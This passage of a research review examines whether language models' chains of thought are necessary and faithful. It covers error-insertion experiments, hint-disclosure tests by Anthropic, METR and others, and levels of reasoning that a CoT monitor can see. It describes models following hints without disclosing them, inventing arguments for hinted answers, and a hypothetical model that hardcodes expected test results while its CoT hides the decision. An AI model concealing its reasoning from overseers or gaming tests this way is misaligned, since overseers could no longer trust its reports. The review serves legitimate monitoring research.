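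Zhai and colleagues also gave the shortened CoTs to GPT-4o mini, which doesn't write a long CoT of its own. Based on GPT-4o mini's answers, only 31% of Qwen3's MATH-500 steps were redundant, compared with 91% based on Qwen3's own answers. They think Qwen3 is better at reading its own style of reasoning. Qwen3 may also have supplied the missing steps itself. The increase in the number of steps on harder problems is therefore better evidence about whether a model needs its CoT than the share of steps that are redundant.

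### Inserting an error into a short CoT

Jia and Mu ran the largest corruption test across question sets of different difficulty. They had Gemma-2-9B-IT answer questions from GSM8K, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), whose tasks range from arithmetic to detecting sarcasm. From 11,390 questions, they kept 7,691 correct answers with at least three reasoning steps. They then altered one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the chain of thought and made the model continue from there.

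On GSM8K, the researchers changed a number or an operator. For example, a step in which someone has 5 apples, buys 3 more and now has 8 might become one in which she buys 7 and has 12. On MMLU and BBH, they inserted a sentence that might confidently assert a wrong answer, rule out the right one, reverse a conclusion, draw a misleading analogy or contradict a fact. In a CoT about mitochondria, for example, they inserted a claim that the answer is clearly the Golgi apparatus.

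This gave 21,238 continuations for Gemma. Jia and Mu then repeated the test on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1.

| Question set | Gemma: accuracy | Gemma: error propagation | Llama: accuracy | Llama: error propagation | DeepSeek distill: accuracy | DeepSeek distill: error propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% | 55.3% | 12.4% | 38.5% | 5.1% |
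| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% | 40.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% | 2.7% |
| BBH | 57.9% | 40.9% | 40.1% | 65.5% | 20.2% | 16.8% |

Gemma and Llama each followed errors more often on the sets where they were less accurate. Llama was less accurate than Gemma on every set and followed errors more often. But these figures don't separate the effect of difficulty from that of error type, because GSM8K was both the easiest set for Gemma and the only one with numerical errors.

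To separate them, Jia and Mu tried text errors on GSM8K and numerical errors on BBH's multistep arithmetic, where the model must evaluate long expressions.

| Inserted error | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Text | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Numerical errors propagated sixteen times as often on the harder arithmetic as on the easier. Llama showed a similar rise, from about 12% to about 78%. This is the study's best evidence that models depend on their CoTs when a calculation is hard, because both tasks need arithmetic and the errors are of the same kind.

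However, the 3.9% combines two kinds of numerical error. Gemma followed a changed operator in 2.6% of cases and a changed number in 8.6%. Measured from 8.6%, the rise to 64.5% is still large, at about sevenfold.

The table also shows that, on the harder task, Gemma followed a wrong number more than three times as often as a wrong statement. On two other BBH tasks, evaluating logical expressions and counting objects, it followed numerical errors in only 19% and 16% of cases, slightly less often than text errors. Jia and Mu explain that a changed number damages the computation only if the task is arithmetic, and is irrelevant otherwise. This explanation is plausible, but it means the large increase comes from one subtask.

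They also tested whether any sufficiently disruptive error would derail a weak model on a hard problem by adding 1 to a number, doubling it, or doubling it and adding 3. The model followed these errors in 68%, 66% and 65% of cases on multistep arithmetic, and in 6%, 6% and 9% on GSM8K. Because the model followed the smallest change about as often as the largest, the size of the error can't explain the difference between the tasks.

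Jia and Mu always took the model's most probable next token, which largely rules out random variation, but the sweep didn't include a harmless rewording for comparison.

There is some evidence that the model took up the inserted content. Its continuation repeated more of the tokens that appeared only in the altered step when its final answer was wrong. On GSM8K, it repeated 38% of these tokens when the error propagated and 27% when the model bypassed it. On BBH, the shares were only 1.7% and 0.8%, so the evidence there is weak.

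### Low accuracy is not the same as needing a CoT

Jia and Mu measure difficulty by the model's accuracy with a CoT rather than by the reasoning gain, so a question set counts as hard whether the model has to work through many steps or lacks the knowledge. We would expect the model to need its CoT only in the first case.

Jia and Mu regard the comparison between 29 MMLU subjects as their cleanest evidence, because every question has four options and every subject received the same kinds of error. Propagation ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology, where Gemma was 93% accurate, to 52.2% in college mathematics, where it was 36% accurate.

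But the highest rate, 53.7%, was in a subject called global facts, which mostly tests recall. Gemma may have needed its written steps in college mathematics, but they would probably contribute little to remembering a statistic. More likely, it was unsure of the answer and deferred to a sentence that asserted one. This rate is based on only 54 continuations, so the true rate could be from about 41% to 66%, but even the lower end is well above the average for MMLU.

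On MMLU, Gemma gave a wrong answer in 31.0% of cases after a confident assertion of that answer, but in only 8.5% after a contradicted fact. This also suggests that Gemma wasn't mainly building on its earlier steps, since a false premise should then have misled it too. Jia and Mu caution that this ranking of errors isn't stable, because contradicted facts were among the more effective errors on GSM8K.

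Llama was the clearest example of what Jia and Mu call deference. When they inserted sentences asserting a wrong number into its GSM8K solutions, it wrote nothing further in 97.7% of cases, apparently because it treated the assertion as the final answer. They counted these cases as error propagation but left them out of their main results.

Accuracy with a CoT doesn't predict error propagation well across models either. Llama got 55% of GSM8K right and followed 12% of errors, while Gemma got 58% of BBH right and followed 41%. The comparison is imperfect because the errors were numerical in GSM8K and textual in BBH, but something besides accuracy must account for the difference.

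The way Jia and Mu selected questions may also exaggerate the effect of difficulty. They kept only correct answers, and more of these are lucky or uncertain on a hard set, so almost any disturbance could overturn them. They acknowledge that BBH probably has too many questions at the edge of the model's ability, but reply that the selection biases every difficulty level in the same direction. However, the bias is probably larger on harder questions, which would still make the increase with difficulty look steeper than it is.

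A model that defers to an inserted sentence has used its CoT, but showing that it also needed the CoT would require measuring no-CoT accuracy in each subject. If Gemma's accuracy were much lower without a CoT in college mathematics but about the same in global facts, it would have needed the CoT only in mathematics, despite the similar propagation rates in the two subjects.

### How much of the result is due to difficulty?

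Jia and Mu pooled 28,584 continuations from their main and extra tests and fitted a logistic regression to predict whether an error propagates. Adding the type of error reduced the deviance, a measure of how badly the regression fits the data, by 29. Adding difficulty reduced it by another 3,567, and letting the two interact reduced it by a further 14. Difficulty therefore accounts for 98.8% of the total reduction, which is a share of what the regression explains, not of all the variation in the model's behaviour.

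"Difficulty" in this regression is a rank from 1 to 4, assigned to GSM8K, MMLU, most of BBH and multistep arithmetic, in that order. Any other difference between these sets, such as subject matter or answer format, therefore also counts as difficulty. The highest rank contains only numerical errors, so it excludes the 612 text errors on multistep arithmetic, even though the type of error changed the propagation rate on this task by 46 percentage points.

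Jia and Mu report that difficulty still accounted for 96.7% when they entered it before the type of error, and for 97.1% when they merged the two BBH ranks. The result is therefore robust to those choices, but both checks still rank whole datasets, so they can't separate difficulty from other differences between the datasets.

The BBH rate is probably too high. Jia and Mu had two people label 500 of Gemma's continuations. The annotators always agreed with each other on whether an error had propagated, but they sometimes disagreed with the automatic labels on BBH. They judged 18 supposed propagations to be bypasses. In all 18, the program that extracts final answers had failed, usually by picking up a stray "A" from the text when the model's actual answer was correct.

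Sixty of the 500 continuations were a simple random sample. In that sample, the annotators found that errors propagated in 6 of 25 BBH cases (24%), compared with 11 (44%) according to the automatic labels. They found propagation in 4 of 27 MMLU cases, compared with 5 by the automatic labels, and in none of the 8 GSM8K cases, the same as the automatic labels. As Jia and Mu point out, the order of the three datasets is the same under both sets of labels, but 6 of 25 and 4 of 27 are too close to show by themselves that errors propagate more often on BBH than on MMLU.

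The extraction errors affected tasks whose answers are words or letters. Some of the highest rates in BBH come from these tasks, including 97% for identifying geometric shapes and 87% for spotting formal fallacies, so these figures deserve little weight. Multistep arithmetic shouldn't have this problem because its answers are whole numbers, but the annotators did not check its numerical errors directly.

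### Do reasoning models follow fewer errors?

The DeepSeek distill followed errors far less often than Gemma and Llama, even though its accuracy was mostly lower. It also followed them less often on MMLU than on GSM8K, although it was more accurate on MMLU. Jia and Mu suggest that reasoning training taught the model to check its own work. They attribute the unexpected difference between the benchmarks partly to a filter that kept only responses with at least four steps, which changed the mix of MMLU questions.

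A simpler explanation for at least some of the difference is where Jia and Mu inserted their errors. A reasoning model thinks at length and then usually writes a shorter solution. They put the errors in that solution, after the model had already worked through the problem. If its thinking was still in the context, the model could copy the correct value from there. Inserting errors into the solution therefore does little to test whether the model needed its thinking.

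von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, altered the thinking itself. They took 600 olympiad mathematics problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems, and intervened at five points in the CoTs of nine open reasoning models. Sometimes they added a wrong step or a made-up mathematical fact. In other cases they used random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia, the start of an unrelated CoT, a correct step by another model or a paraphrase. The original model then continued eight times from each altered CoT.

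Most models gave the right answer in at least five of the eight attempts on nearly every problem, whatever the researchers had inserted. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least often. The two strongest, EXAONE-Deep-32B and QwQ-32B, remained more than 99% accurate even when the researchers inserted up to five wrong steps and let the model do some reasoning of its own after each.

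But these problems were not necessarily hard for the models. The researchers kept only those that all nine models had solved, and an olympiad problem that a 1.5-billion-parameter model can solve may be easy for one with 32 billion. The study therefore shows that reasoning models repair errors well on problems comfortably within their ability, but leaves open what they do on problems they can barely solve.

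It also shows why a harmless change makes a useful comparison. The paraphrase lowered accuracy more consistently than any of the errors did. It removed expressions of doubt such as "wait", and the models then continued in the same confident style. When the researchers paraphrased just the first tenth of the CoT, several models wrote about 60% less than before. The comparison isn't exact, because the paraphrase replaced everything up to the chosen point, while most of the other changes affected only one step.

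In another experiment, von Recum and colleagues had one model continue another's altered CoT. QwQ-32B recovered on 97% of problems when it took over from the smallest model. The smallest model recovered on 67% when it took over from QwQ-32B, barely more than the 65% when it continued its own CoT. The ability of the model that continues the CoT evidently matters much more than which model wrote the first 30% of it.

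Reasoning training probably contributes to this ability, but it's hard to say how much. On a benchmark where models must find the first mistake in a CoT, QwQ-32B found 90% of mistakes in multistep arithmetic and GPT-4 found 44%, but GPT-4 is an older model. The thinking and non-thinking versions of Qwen3-30B scored almost the same on the arithmetic, 76.4% and 76.0%, though in word sorting the thinking version found 51% of mistakes and the non-thinking version found 3%.

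### Why early errors do more damage

In Jia and Mu's test, errors propagated in 33.5% of cases when they came a quarter of the way through the CoT, 27.4% halfway through and 22.5% three quarters of the way through. Earlier errors propagated more often partly because more steps remained after them. The rate was 19.7% when the original CoT had one or two steps left and 41.0% when it had nine or more.

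The number of remaining steps doesn't fully explain how often errors propagate. Among CoTs with three or four steps left, early, middle and late errors propagated 29.4%, 23.1% and 30.6% of the time. The late rate was high because many of these CoTs came from BBH, where errors propagated more often overall. Jia and Mu conclude that position, remaining steps and difficulty all matter, but say they don't have enough data to control for all three at once.

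Von Recum and colleagues found that early changes to the CoT also did more damage in reasoning models, and *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports that a wrong first step typically lowered accuracy by 3.7% to 11.4%, compared with giving the model only the question. The model may already have written the result that matters before a late error appears, so a researcher who inserts errors only near the end will tend to underestimate how much the model uses its CoT.

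### Self-correction can be part of using a CoT

When a model explicitly corrects an error in its chain of thought (CoT), the unchanged final answer isn't evidence that the model ignores its CoT. The model must have processed the error to correct it, and the written correction becomes part of the CoT it continues from.

Suppose a model can track five cups through eight shuffles only by writing down the arrangement after each one. A researcher swaps two cups in the fourth written arrangement. The model writes that this arrangement doesn't match the fourth shuffle, corrects it and works through the remaining four shuffles. The answer doesn't change, even though the model couldn't have reached it without writing.

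Repairs also make a CoT longer. In the study by von Recum and colleagues, a wrong step lengthened the CoTs of eight of the nine models by 9% to 32%, while a correct step written by another model changed their length by −0.3% to 14%. The ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote about five times as much in both cases. The extra length after an error suggests that most models do some of the repair in writing. It doesn't prove that they have to, because reasoning models also write a lot that they don't need.

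Counts of self-correction are less reliable than counts of propagation, because it's often unclear whether a model noticed the error. Jia and Mu had a language model judge this, and tried four versions of its instructions. Among continuations in which the error hadn't propagated, the judge classed between 4% and 89% as bypass, depending on the version. Of 119 continuations that it labelled as self-correction under the main version, the human annotators classed 86 as bypass, often because the tested model never engaged with the inserted claim.

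A bypass is harder to interpret than an open repair, because the model may have recomputed the altered step without writing it down. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserts arithmetic errors into reasoning models' CoTs on GSM8K and MATH-500, then checks the rest of the thinking and the final answer separately, which can help identify such cases. If the thinking ends with a wrong result but the final answer is right, the model has repaired the error outside its written thinking.

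When a model openly corrects an error in its written reasoning, a researcher can delete the correction, leave the error in place and force an immediate answer. If the answer is now wrong, the model was relying on the correction. The researcher should also force an answer at the same point with the correction left in, to rule out the possibility that forcing the answer caused the mistake.

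## Do models disclose hints that they can use only by reasoning?

Hint tests, which check whether a CoT mentions a hint in the prompt, have produced seemingly contradictory results. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) summarises a study by Yanda Chen and colleagues, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed 25% of the hints it had used and DeepSeek-R1 disclosed 39%. The models seemed to disclose fewer hints when the question was harder. Four months later, METR found that models almost always disclosed hints that were hard to use.

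### Hard questions and hard hints

In a hint test, the model has to answer a question, and to follow the hint it also has to work out which answer the hint points to. Either task can be hard. In the television question, a researcher who wants to point to B could write that a Stanford professor favours B, which the model can simply copy. Or she could number the letters from A = 0 and write that the answer is the letter (X + C) mod 4. In this numbering X is 23 and C is 2, so the sum is 25, which leaves 1 when divided by 4, and letter 1 is B. The question is the same in both cases, but only the second hint requires the model to work out which letter it points to.

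Anthropic compared questions by their difficulty. A graduate-level physics question may take pages of reasoning, but copying a letter from a line of metadata is as easy there as on a primary-school question. METR tested three of Anthropic's hints (the professor, the metadata and a piece of grading code) on three models, and every model could get the answer from each hint immediately. Bürger and colleagues found that Qwen3 models chose the hinted option on multiple-choice questions more often without a CoT than with one. Anthropic acknowledges that its tasks were too easy to require a CoT, and that on harder tasks a model might not be able to avoid mentioning its true reasoning.

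*When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reasoning that computes an answer from reasoning that rationalises an answer the model already has. If a hint is easy to use, the chain of thought can be a rationalisation no matter how hard the question is.

This explains why disclosure needn't rise on harder questions, but not why it fell. Chance may be part of the reason. METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond without any hint. The model got 52 wrong on the first run and 16 of those right on the second. If the second prompt had contained a hint to the right answer, a simple count would have included 16 undisclosed uses of a hint that had no effect. Such changes of answer can happen more often on hard questions. Chen and colleagues corrected for lucky guesses, but METR points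 out that they assumed the model was equally likely to guess any option. A model that can rule out two of four options will guess right half the time.

Anthropic also tried to raise disclosure by training Claude on difficult maths and coding problems, where it would have to rely more on its CoT. Disclosure at first rose by 63% on one test and 41% on the other, relative to its starting level, but then levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA, even with much more training. This may be because the training made the CoT more useful for solving problems, while the hints remained as easy to copy as before.

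### METR's test with harder hints

METR took 199 problems with whole-number answers from mathematics competitions and existing test sets. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 29% of them when given ten attempts at each. METR also tested Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B. For each model, it kept only the problems that the model had failed on all ten attempts, so that a correct answer would have to come from the hint.

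METR then wrote 131 hints. Ninety came from pairing each of 15 formats, such as an email or the output of a program, with each of six ways of giving the number. It wrote the other 41 by hand.

| How the hint gives the number | Example | METR's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | A professor says what the answer is | Easy |
| Counting | How many even numbers there are from 0 to 19, plus 9 | Easy |
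| Shifting bits | The hexadecimal number 16, moved two binary places to the left | Medium |
| Arithmetic | 123 × 456 + 789 | Hard |
| Length of a text | The number of characters in a line of Latin, plus 7 | Hard |
| Character codes | The sum of the numeric codes of those characters, plus 13 | Hard |

One hint looked like a record of changes to a program. In it, someone had updated the expected answer to the length of the Latin line plus 4,002. The line has 54 characters, so the hinted answer was 4,056.

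To find out which hints a model could use without a CoT, METR showed it each hint without the maths problem and asked for the number immediately. It did this with about 100 versions of the hint, each pointing to a different number, and called the share of correct replies the no-CoT credence. METR called a hint trivial for that model if the share was at least 99%, and said that the hint required a CoT if the share was at most 1%. It describes this measure as a very rough proxy for whether the model needs a CoT. METR also dropped any hint that the model decoded less than 95% of the time with a CoT, because a model that can't decode a hint has no decoding to disclose.

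In 21,272 runs with hints that required a CoT, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed how it had decoded the hint nor mentioned using one. In the example METR gives, the hint was the length of the Latin line plus 59. The model tried a few small cases of the maths problem and then gave the correct answer, 113, without counting anything. METR can't rule out that the model solved some of these problems by itself, since its only evidence that the model couldn't was ten failed attempts.

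The 21,272 runs make the result look more general than it is. METR produced them by combining each hint with about 100 maths problems, three models and six prompts. On average, only about 55 hints required a CoT, and many of those came from the same templates. If some kinds of hint are easier to use without disclosure than others, the effective sample size is closer to 55 than to 21,272. Even if those 55 hints were independent and none often led to undisclosed use, as many as 5% of similar hints could still do so.

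The no-CoT credence may also be too low, because METR measured it by having the models answer immediately. A model that writes 1,000 tokens about the maths problem gets 1,000 more forward passes, and could try to decode the hint in each of them. In some preliminary tests, METR added meaningless filler tokens before the answer and saw no significant effect, so the extra passes probably didn't matter much for its three models. But Greenblatt later found that filler helped Claude Opus 4.5, so a test on newer models should also measure the credence with filler.

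### How much depends on the definition

The figure of three failures depends on what METR counted as disclosure, for which it used two definitions. Under strict faithfulness, the model has to acknowledge that it used a hint. Under relaxed faithfulness, it only has to show every major step of the reasoning, even if it never explains where the steps came from.

METR illustrates the difference with the hint "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". In one invented CoT, the model says it dreamed that it should multiply 8 by 2, gets 16, and later adds 7 to get 23. This CoT is unfaithful in the strict sense because the model lies about where the calculation came from, but faithful in the relaxed sense because a reader can follow the calculation. Another CoT, in which the model says divine inspiration revealed the answer 23, is unfaithful in both senses.

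Models didn't reliably disclose hints under the strict definition, even when they needed a CoT to decode them. Under the relaxed definition, every model passed more than 97% of the time when its no-CoT credence was 70% or lower. Anthropic's figures of 25% and 39% counted only explicit mentions of the hint, so METR's result doesn't directly reverse them.

METR also applied the relaxed definition to easy hints, and models often failed it there. But a model has to do different things to meet the definition for easy and hard hints. If a hint states the answer outright, there are no steps to show, so the model can pass only by mentioning the hint. If a hint requires arithmetic that the model can't do silently, the model passes by writing down the arithmetic, which it had to do anyway. METR therefore found mainly that models wrote the necessary steps in a form people could read. This is useful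 to an overseer, who can see a calculation that has nothing to do with the question, but it is weaker evidence that a model will admit what it's doing.

OpenAI's model o3 judged the CoTs, and its verdicts seem reliable when it marked a CoT as faithful. A person who checked 105 of the CoTs agreed with every relaxed verdict, although only four of those CoTs were unfaithful. METR then read all the runs that o3 had marked as unfaithful where the no-CoT credence was 70% or lower, and found that the CoT was faithful in 80% of them. METR didn't check the runs that o3 had passed in the same systematic way, though it says it never came across a failure that o3 had missed.

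METR also tested whether a reader who didn't know the hint could tell that a model had used one. It gave o3 the maths problem, the CoT and the answer, but not the original prompt. On average, o3 detected 99.3% of the runs that used a hint and correctly identified 96.2% of those that didn't. It still detected about 99% of the runs that used hints the models could always decode immediately, even though many of these CoTs were unfaithful under both definitions.

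Part of the explanation is probably that the maths problems were too hard for the model. If a correct answer follows a failed attempt at a solution, the obvious explanation is that the model used a hint. An overseer would have less evidence of this if the model could also have solved the problem without the hint. METR acknowledges that o3 may partly have recognised other differences between the runs rather than the use of a hint, because the runs without hints came from easier problems and different prompts.

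### Getting models to use the hint

A model can disclose that it used a hint only if it used one. With an ordinary prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of METR's hints more than 85% of the time and kept working on the maths problem. According to METR, Anthropic had a similar difficulty with Claude Opus 4.

METR could have analysed only the few runs in which the model used the hint, but these may be unusual. For example, a model may be more likely to use a hint that it happens to decode at once, since that takes no extra work. The analysis would then include too many runs in which the model didn't need its CoT.

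To avoid this, METR labelled the maths problem as unsolvable and the hint as a solvable problem, and told the model never to attempt unsolvable problems. It kept only the hints that a Claude model used in at least 95% of runs. Qwen3 used the hints less often, so METR accepted rates of 60% to 70% when it looked at that model separately. Its averages across models use the 95% minimum, which excludes most of the Qwen3 data, so they mainly describe two Claude models from 2025.

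The new prompt also changed what the test measures. It made decoding the hint the assigned task, so models had no reason to hide the calculation. METR acknowledges that its prompt may have made models mention the hints unusually often, and calls hint use a strained stand-in for the dangerous behaviour that overseers want to catch. The results are good evidence that a model writes readable steps for a calculation it can't do silently, but they don't show whether it would disclose as readily a hint it hadn't been told to use.

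### Computed hints without instructions to use them

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) left the choice to the model in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, a fuller version of Dhoot's forum post. They repeated an earlier test, which had covered only Google's Gemini models, on 11 models from six families.

Each model got 60 GPQA questions that it could usually answer. The hints pointed to a wrong option, whereas METR's had pointed to the right answer, so a model that followed one had to give up an answer it could have reached by itself. The simple hint put the wrong letter in a block of metadata. The computed hints came in five families with three levels each. All the examples in the table point to option C, with the letters numbered from A = 0 in the calculations.

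| Family | Easiest level | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | (X + D) mod 4 | (D × V + X) mod 4 |
| Multiplication | (381 × 350) mod 4 | (42,098 × 4,657) mod 4 |
| Repeated updates | Three updates | Eight updates |
| Elimination | Not A, and in an odd position | At most third, at least second, and in an odd position |
| Indirection | (D + V) mod 4 gives a position in the sequence CBDA | (R × N + H) mod 4 gives a position in the same sequence |

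A model sometimes chooses the hinted option by accident, so Dhoot and colleagues took the share of questions on which the model chose that option without disclosing the hint, and subtracted how often it chose it with no hint. For simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron3-120B to 38 points for GPT-5.5. For computed hints, the difference was close to zero for most models, and 5 points for GPT-5.5 and Qwen3-32B. Qwen3.5-122B had the largest difference for computed hints, 17 points, but its result isn't directly comparable because it received indirection hints instead of arithmetic ones.

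A difference near zero can mean that the model followed hints and disclosed them, or that it hardly followed them at all. Opus 4.8 still followed computed hints often and almost always disclosed them. Most of the other models followed far fewer computed hints than simple ones, so there is less evidence about what they would disclose. For example, if a model follows three hints out of 60 and discloses all three, it could still be failing to disclose as many as 63% of the hints it follows.

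Dhoot and colleagues say that models may have ignored the harder hints because they couldn't decode them, or because they were less inclined to follow a hint once they had to reason about it openly. They say their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. But nearly every model could decode the hints with a CoT, so most models that ignored a hint could have decoded it in writing, even if many couldn't have done so silently.

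This matters to an overseer. If a model ignores a hint only because it can't decode it without a CoT, it might start to use such hints when its abilities improve. An experiment could compare models that can decode a given family of hints without a CoT with models that can't. If both groups ignored the hints equally often, inability to decode them would be a poor explanation.

### Which models needed to reason about which hints?

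Dhoot and colleagues measured the need for reasoning by decode-necessity, which is how much reasoning improves a model's ability to decode the hint. This measure does not show whether the model would follow the hint.

Most models solved the elimination puzzles without a CoT, but gpt-oss-120b needed one, as did OLMo-3-32B at the two harder levels. Most models needed a CoT for multiplication, but Opus 4.8 gained at most 12 points from one. GPT-5.5 gained 44 to 56 points, although the earlier post had listed it among the models that didn't need a CoT. These gains may overstate its need, since it multiplied almost perfectly without a CoT when Baherwani and colleagues gave it solved examples.

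The gains didn't rise steadily with the intended difficulty, and the elimination puzzles suggest one reason. The conditions "in an odd position" and "at least second" already leave only C among the four options, so the extra condition in the hardest version ("at most third") rules nothing out.

OLMo-3-32B nevertheless got worse at these puzzles. Without a CoT, it was right 83% of the time at the first level, 28% at the second and 4% at the third. Random guessing would give 25%, so the model probably favored a particular wrong letter at the third level. Its very large gain from reasoning there may partly reflect this bias in its immediate answers.

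### Disclosure without need

Dhoot and colleagues found that undisclosed hint use was no more common where the reasoning gain was small, as would be expected if models disclosed hints only when they had to. Undisclosed use didn't exceed 30% for any combination of model and hint family, even where the model could decode the hint without a CoT. A decoded hint in the CoT therefore doesn't prove that the model had to write it down. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that post-training has made models inclined to write out their reasoning.

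Some of the apparent improvement from simple to computed hints may come from a change in the standard for disclosure. For simple hints, the judge model checked whether the CoT referred to the planted answer or relied on it. For computed hints, it checked whether the CoT carried out the computation. A model could pass the second test without explaining why it was adding X and D, as with METR's relaxed definition.

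It is also unclear what the 30% is a share of. The paper describes it as unmentioned following, while the earlier post calls it a concealment rate, which Dhoot defined as a share of the cases where the model followed the hint. If it is instead a share of all runs, a model that rarely follows hints would score low even if it never disclosed the ones it followed.

Studies of simple hints give better evidence that models can disclose information they don't need to reason about. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open reasoning models the six types of hint from Anthropic's study, with 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA. When a hint changed the answer, the share of CoTs in which the model acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method and family predicted how often it disclosed hints better than its size did.

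Small differences between such figures mean little. In an earlier comparison by Young, three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave disclosure rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The rate also depends on which text the researchers read. A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking but only about 28.6% of their final answers.

Dhoot and colleagues examined the effect of training more directly by testing OLMo-3 at several stages. They used simple hints and 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and ran each question 20 times. The undisclosed share in the table is corrected for chance.

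| Latest training stage | Followed the hint | Undisclosed share of followed hints |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | 19% | 43% |
| Learning which of two answers people or graders prefer | 15% | 57% |
| Reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check | 10% | 51% |

After the first stage, the model often worked out the right answer, noted that the metadata gave a different one, and openly switched to it. After the second, it was more likely to invent a new argument for the hinted option. The change between the second and third stages isn't statistically significant. Before any of these stages, the model's answers were too erratic to support a conclusion.

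Here too, a CoT labeled "undisclosed" could still mention the planted metadata. After the last stage, 76% of the undisclosed CoTs did. Many referred to a line that gave the question's success rate as 73% rather than the line with the answer. A person reading such a CoT might well notice that the metadata had influenced the model, even though the judge didn't count the mention as disclosure.

### When most models ignore most hints

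METR expects low use of hints to remain a problem, because these tests look for behaviour that developers are trying to eliminate. But all 11 models that Dhoot and colleagues tested, including newer ones such as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, still followed simple hints more often than chance would explain. Cases of hint use are scarcest for computed hints, the kind that could show whether models disclose reasoning they need.

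The disclosure rate counts only the hints that a model follows, so it can be based on very few cases. Suppose one model follows 400 of 1,000 hints and doesn't disclose 40 of those it followed, while another follows 20 of the 1,000 and doesn't disclose 10. The first model's rate of undisclosed use is 10% and the second's is 50%, but the first used four times as many hints without disclosing them. The second model's rate is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 27% to 73%.

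Researchers therefore need to report how often a model follows hints as well as how often it discloses them. In the study by Dhoot and colleagues, one rate didn't predict the other. Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints most often but was in the middle for disclosure. GPT-5.5 followed only a moderate number of hints but disclosed the smallest share of those it followed. The disclosure rates for these models may be too low, because their developers show outsiders only a summary of the reasoning, which may leave out a hint that the full CoT mentioned.

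## How far does passing such a test show that the reasoning is faithful?

If a model fails a problem without its CoT and solves it with one, it needed to write something, but what it wrote may still leave out a fact that shaped the answer. Suppose a model diagnoses a patient from 20 facts. It may have to write out what the blood tests mean, but use the patient's age to choose between two diagnoses without mentioning it. A removal test would correctly show that the CoT was necessary, but someone reading the CoT wouldn't learn that age mattered.

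Bürger and colleagues looked for omissions like this. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues had argued that overseers can rely on a CoT when the model needs it, because the CoT then can't be a justification for an answer the model already has. Bürger and colleagues reply that a model may need its CoT for one part of a task but not for the part an overseer cares about. They therefore distinguish four levels of need, each including the conditions of the levels above it in the table.

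| Level | What the model needs the CoT for | Example, if the overseer wants to know whether age mattered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The diagnosis is easy enough to make at once |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | The model has to convert the laboratory values into familiar units, and can then take age into account in one forward pass |
| 2 | Processing the attribute (here, age) | Age subtly biases the written calculation, so its influence can't be added separately |
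| 3.*m* | At least *m* forward passes in a row devoted mainly to the attribute | The model has to reason about the patient's age for *m* passes |

The same distinction applies to misbehaviour. A model may need a long CoT to discover that it can't solve a programming task honestly. It can then cheat, without further reasoning, by writing the expected test results into the program. The CoT is necessary for the program but not for the decision to cheat, which is Level 1.

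METR's computed hints probably belong at Level 3, because the model had to spend many consecutive passes on the hint itself. Models almost always decoded these hints in readable steps, but that result doesn't show what happens at Levels 1 and 2.

### Counting the influences that a CoT leaves out

To find out whether an attribute matters, Bürger and colleagues have the model answer the same question many times, with and without the sentence that states the attribute. Let $p_1$ be the share of responses that give a chosen target answer when the sentence is there, and $p_0$ the share when it is missing. The excess fraction, a measure from epidemiology, is

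$$R=\frac{\max(0,\;p_1-p_0)}{p_1}$$

This is the smallest share of the target answers that the attribute must have influenced, if the model can reach the target without its help no more often than it does when the sentence is missing. A second language model then reads the CoTs behind those answers and decides which ones use the attribute in their reasoning. If *z* is the share that do, the score is

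$$M=\min\left(1,\;\frac{z}{R}\right)$$

Suppose the model gives the target answer in 500 of 1,000 responses with the attribute and in 400 of 1,000 without it. Then *R* is (0.5 − 0.4)/0.5, or 0.2, so the attribute influenced at least 100 of the 500 answers. If the CoTs for 10 of those 500 answers (2%) use the attribute, the score is 0.02/0.2, or 0.1, which means the influence appears in the CoTs at most a tenth as often as it occurred.

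The score tends to overstate how faithful the reasoning is, because the attribute may also have influenced answers that the model would have reached anyway. Bürger and colleagues give the example of a laboratory value that the model relies on every time it is available. The model always gets the diagnosis right with this value, but it can still get it right half the time from other evidence. *R* is then 0.5, although the value influenced every answer. If half of the CoTs mentioned the value, the score would be a perfect 1, even though the other half left out something that influenced their answers.

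The method can't identify which individual CoTs were influenced, because an answer may also change between two runs by chance. The researchers used 1,000 CoTs per condition and ignored any attribute that changed the answer rate by 8 percentage points or less. With only 100 CoTs per condition, an attribute with no effect could pass that threshold up to 14% of the time. With 1,000, the risk is about 0.02%. They also used one batch of CoTs to choose the attributes and another to score them.

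Level 1 also requires a case to meet their 1% threshold for a necessary CoT, which they check by starting the model's reply with "The final answer is:".

### Two thyroid attributes that the CoTs almost never used

The method needs tasks that are hard without a chain of thought and have many possible answers. Bürger and colleagues chose three: diagnosing one of 10 thyroid conditions from 22 attributes, diagnosing one of 48 diseases from a patient interview, and working out which of 14 Olympic sports an athlete competes in. The target was always the correct answer. Their main results are for Qwen3-8B.

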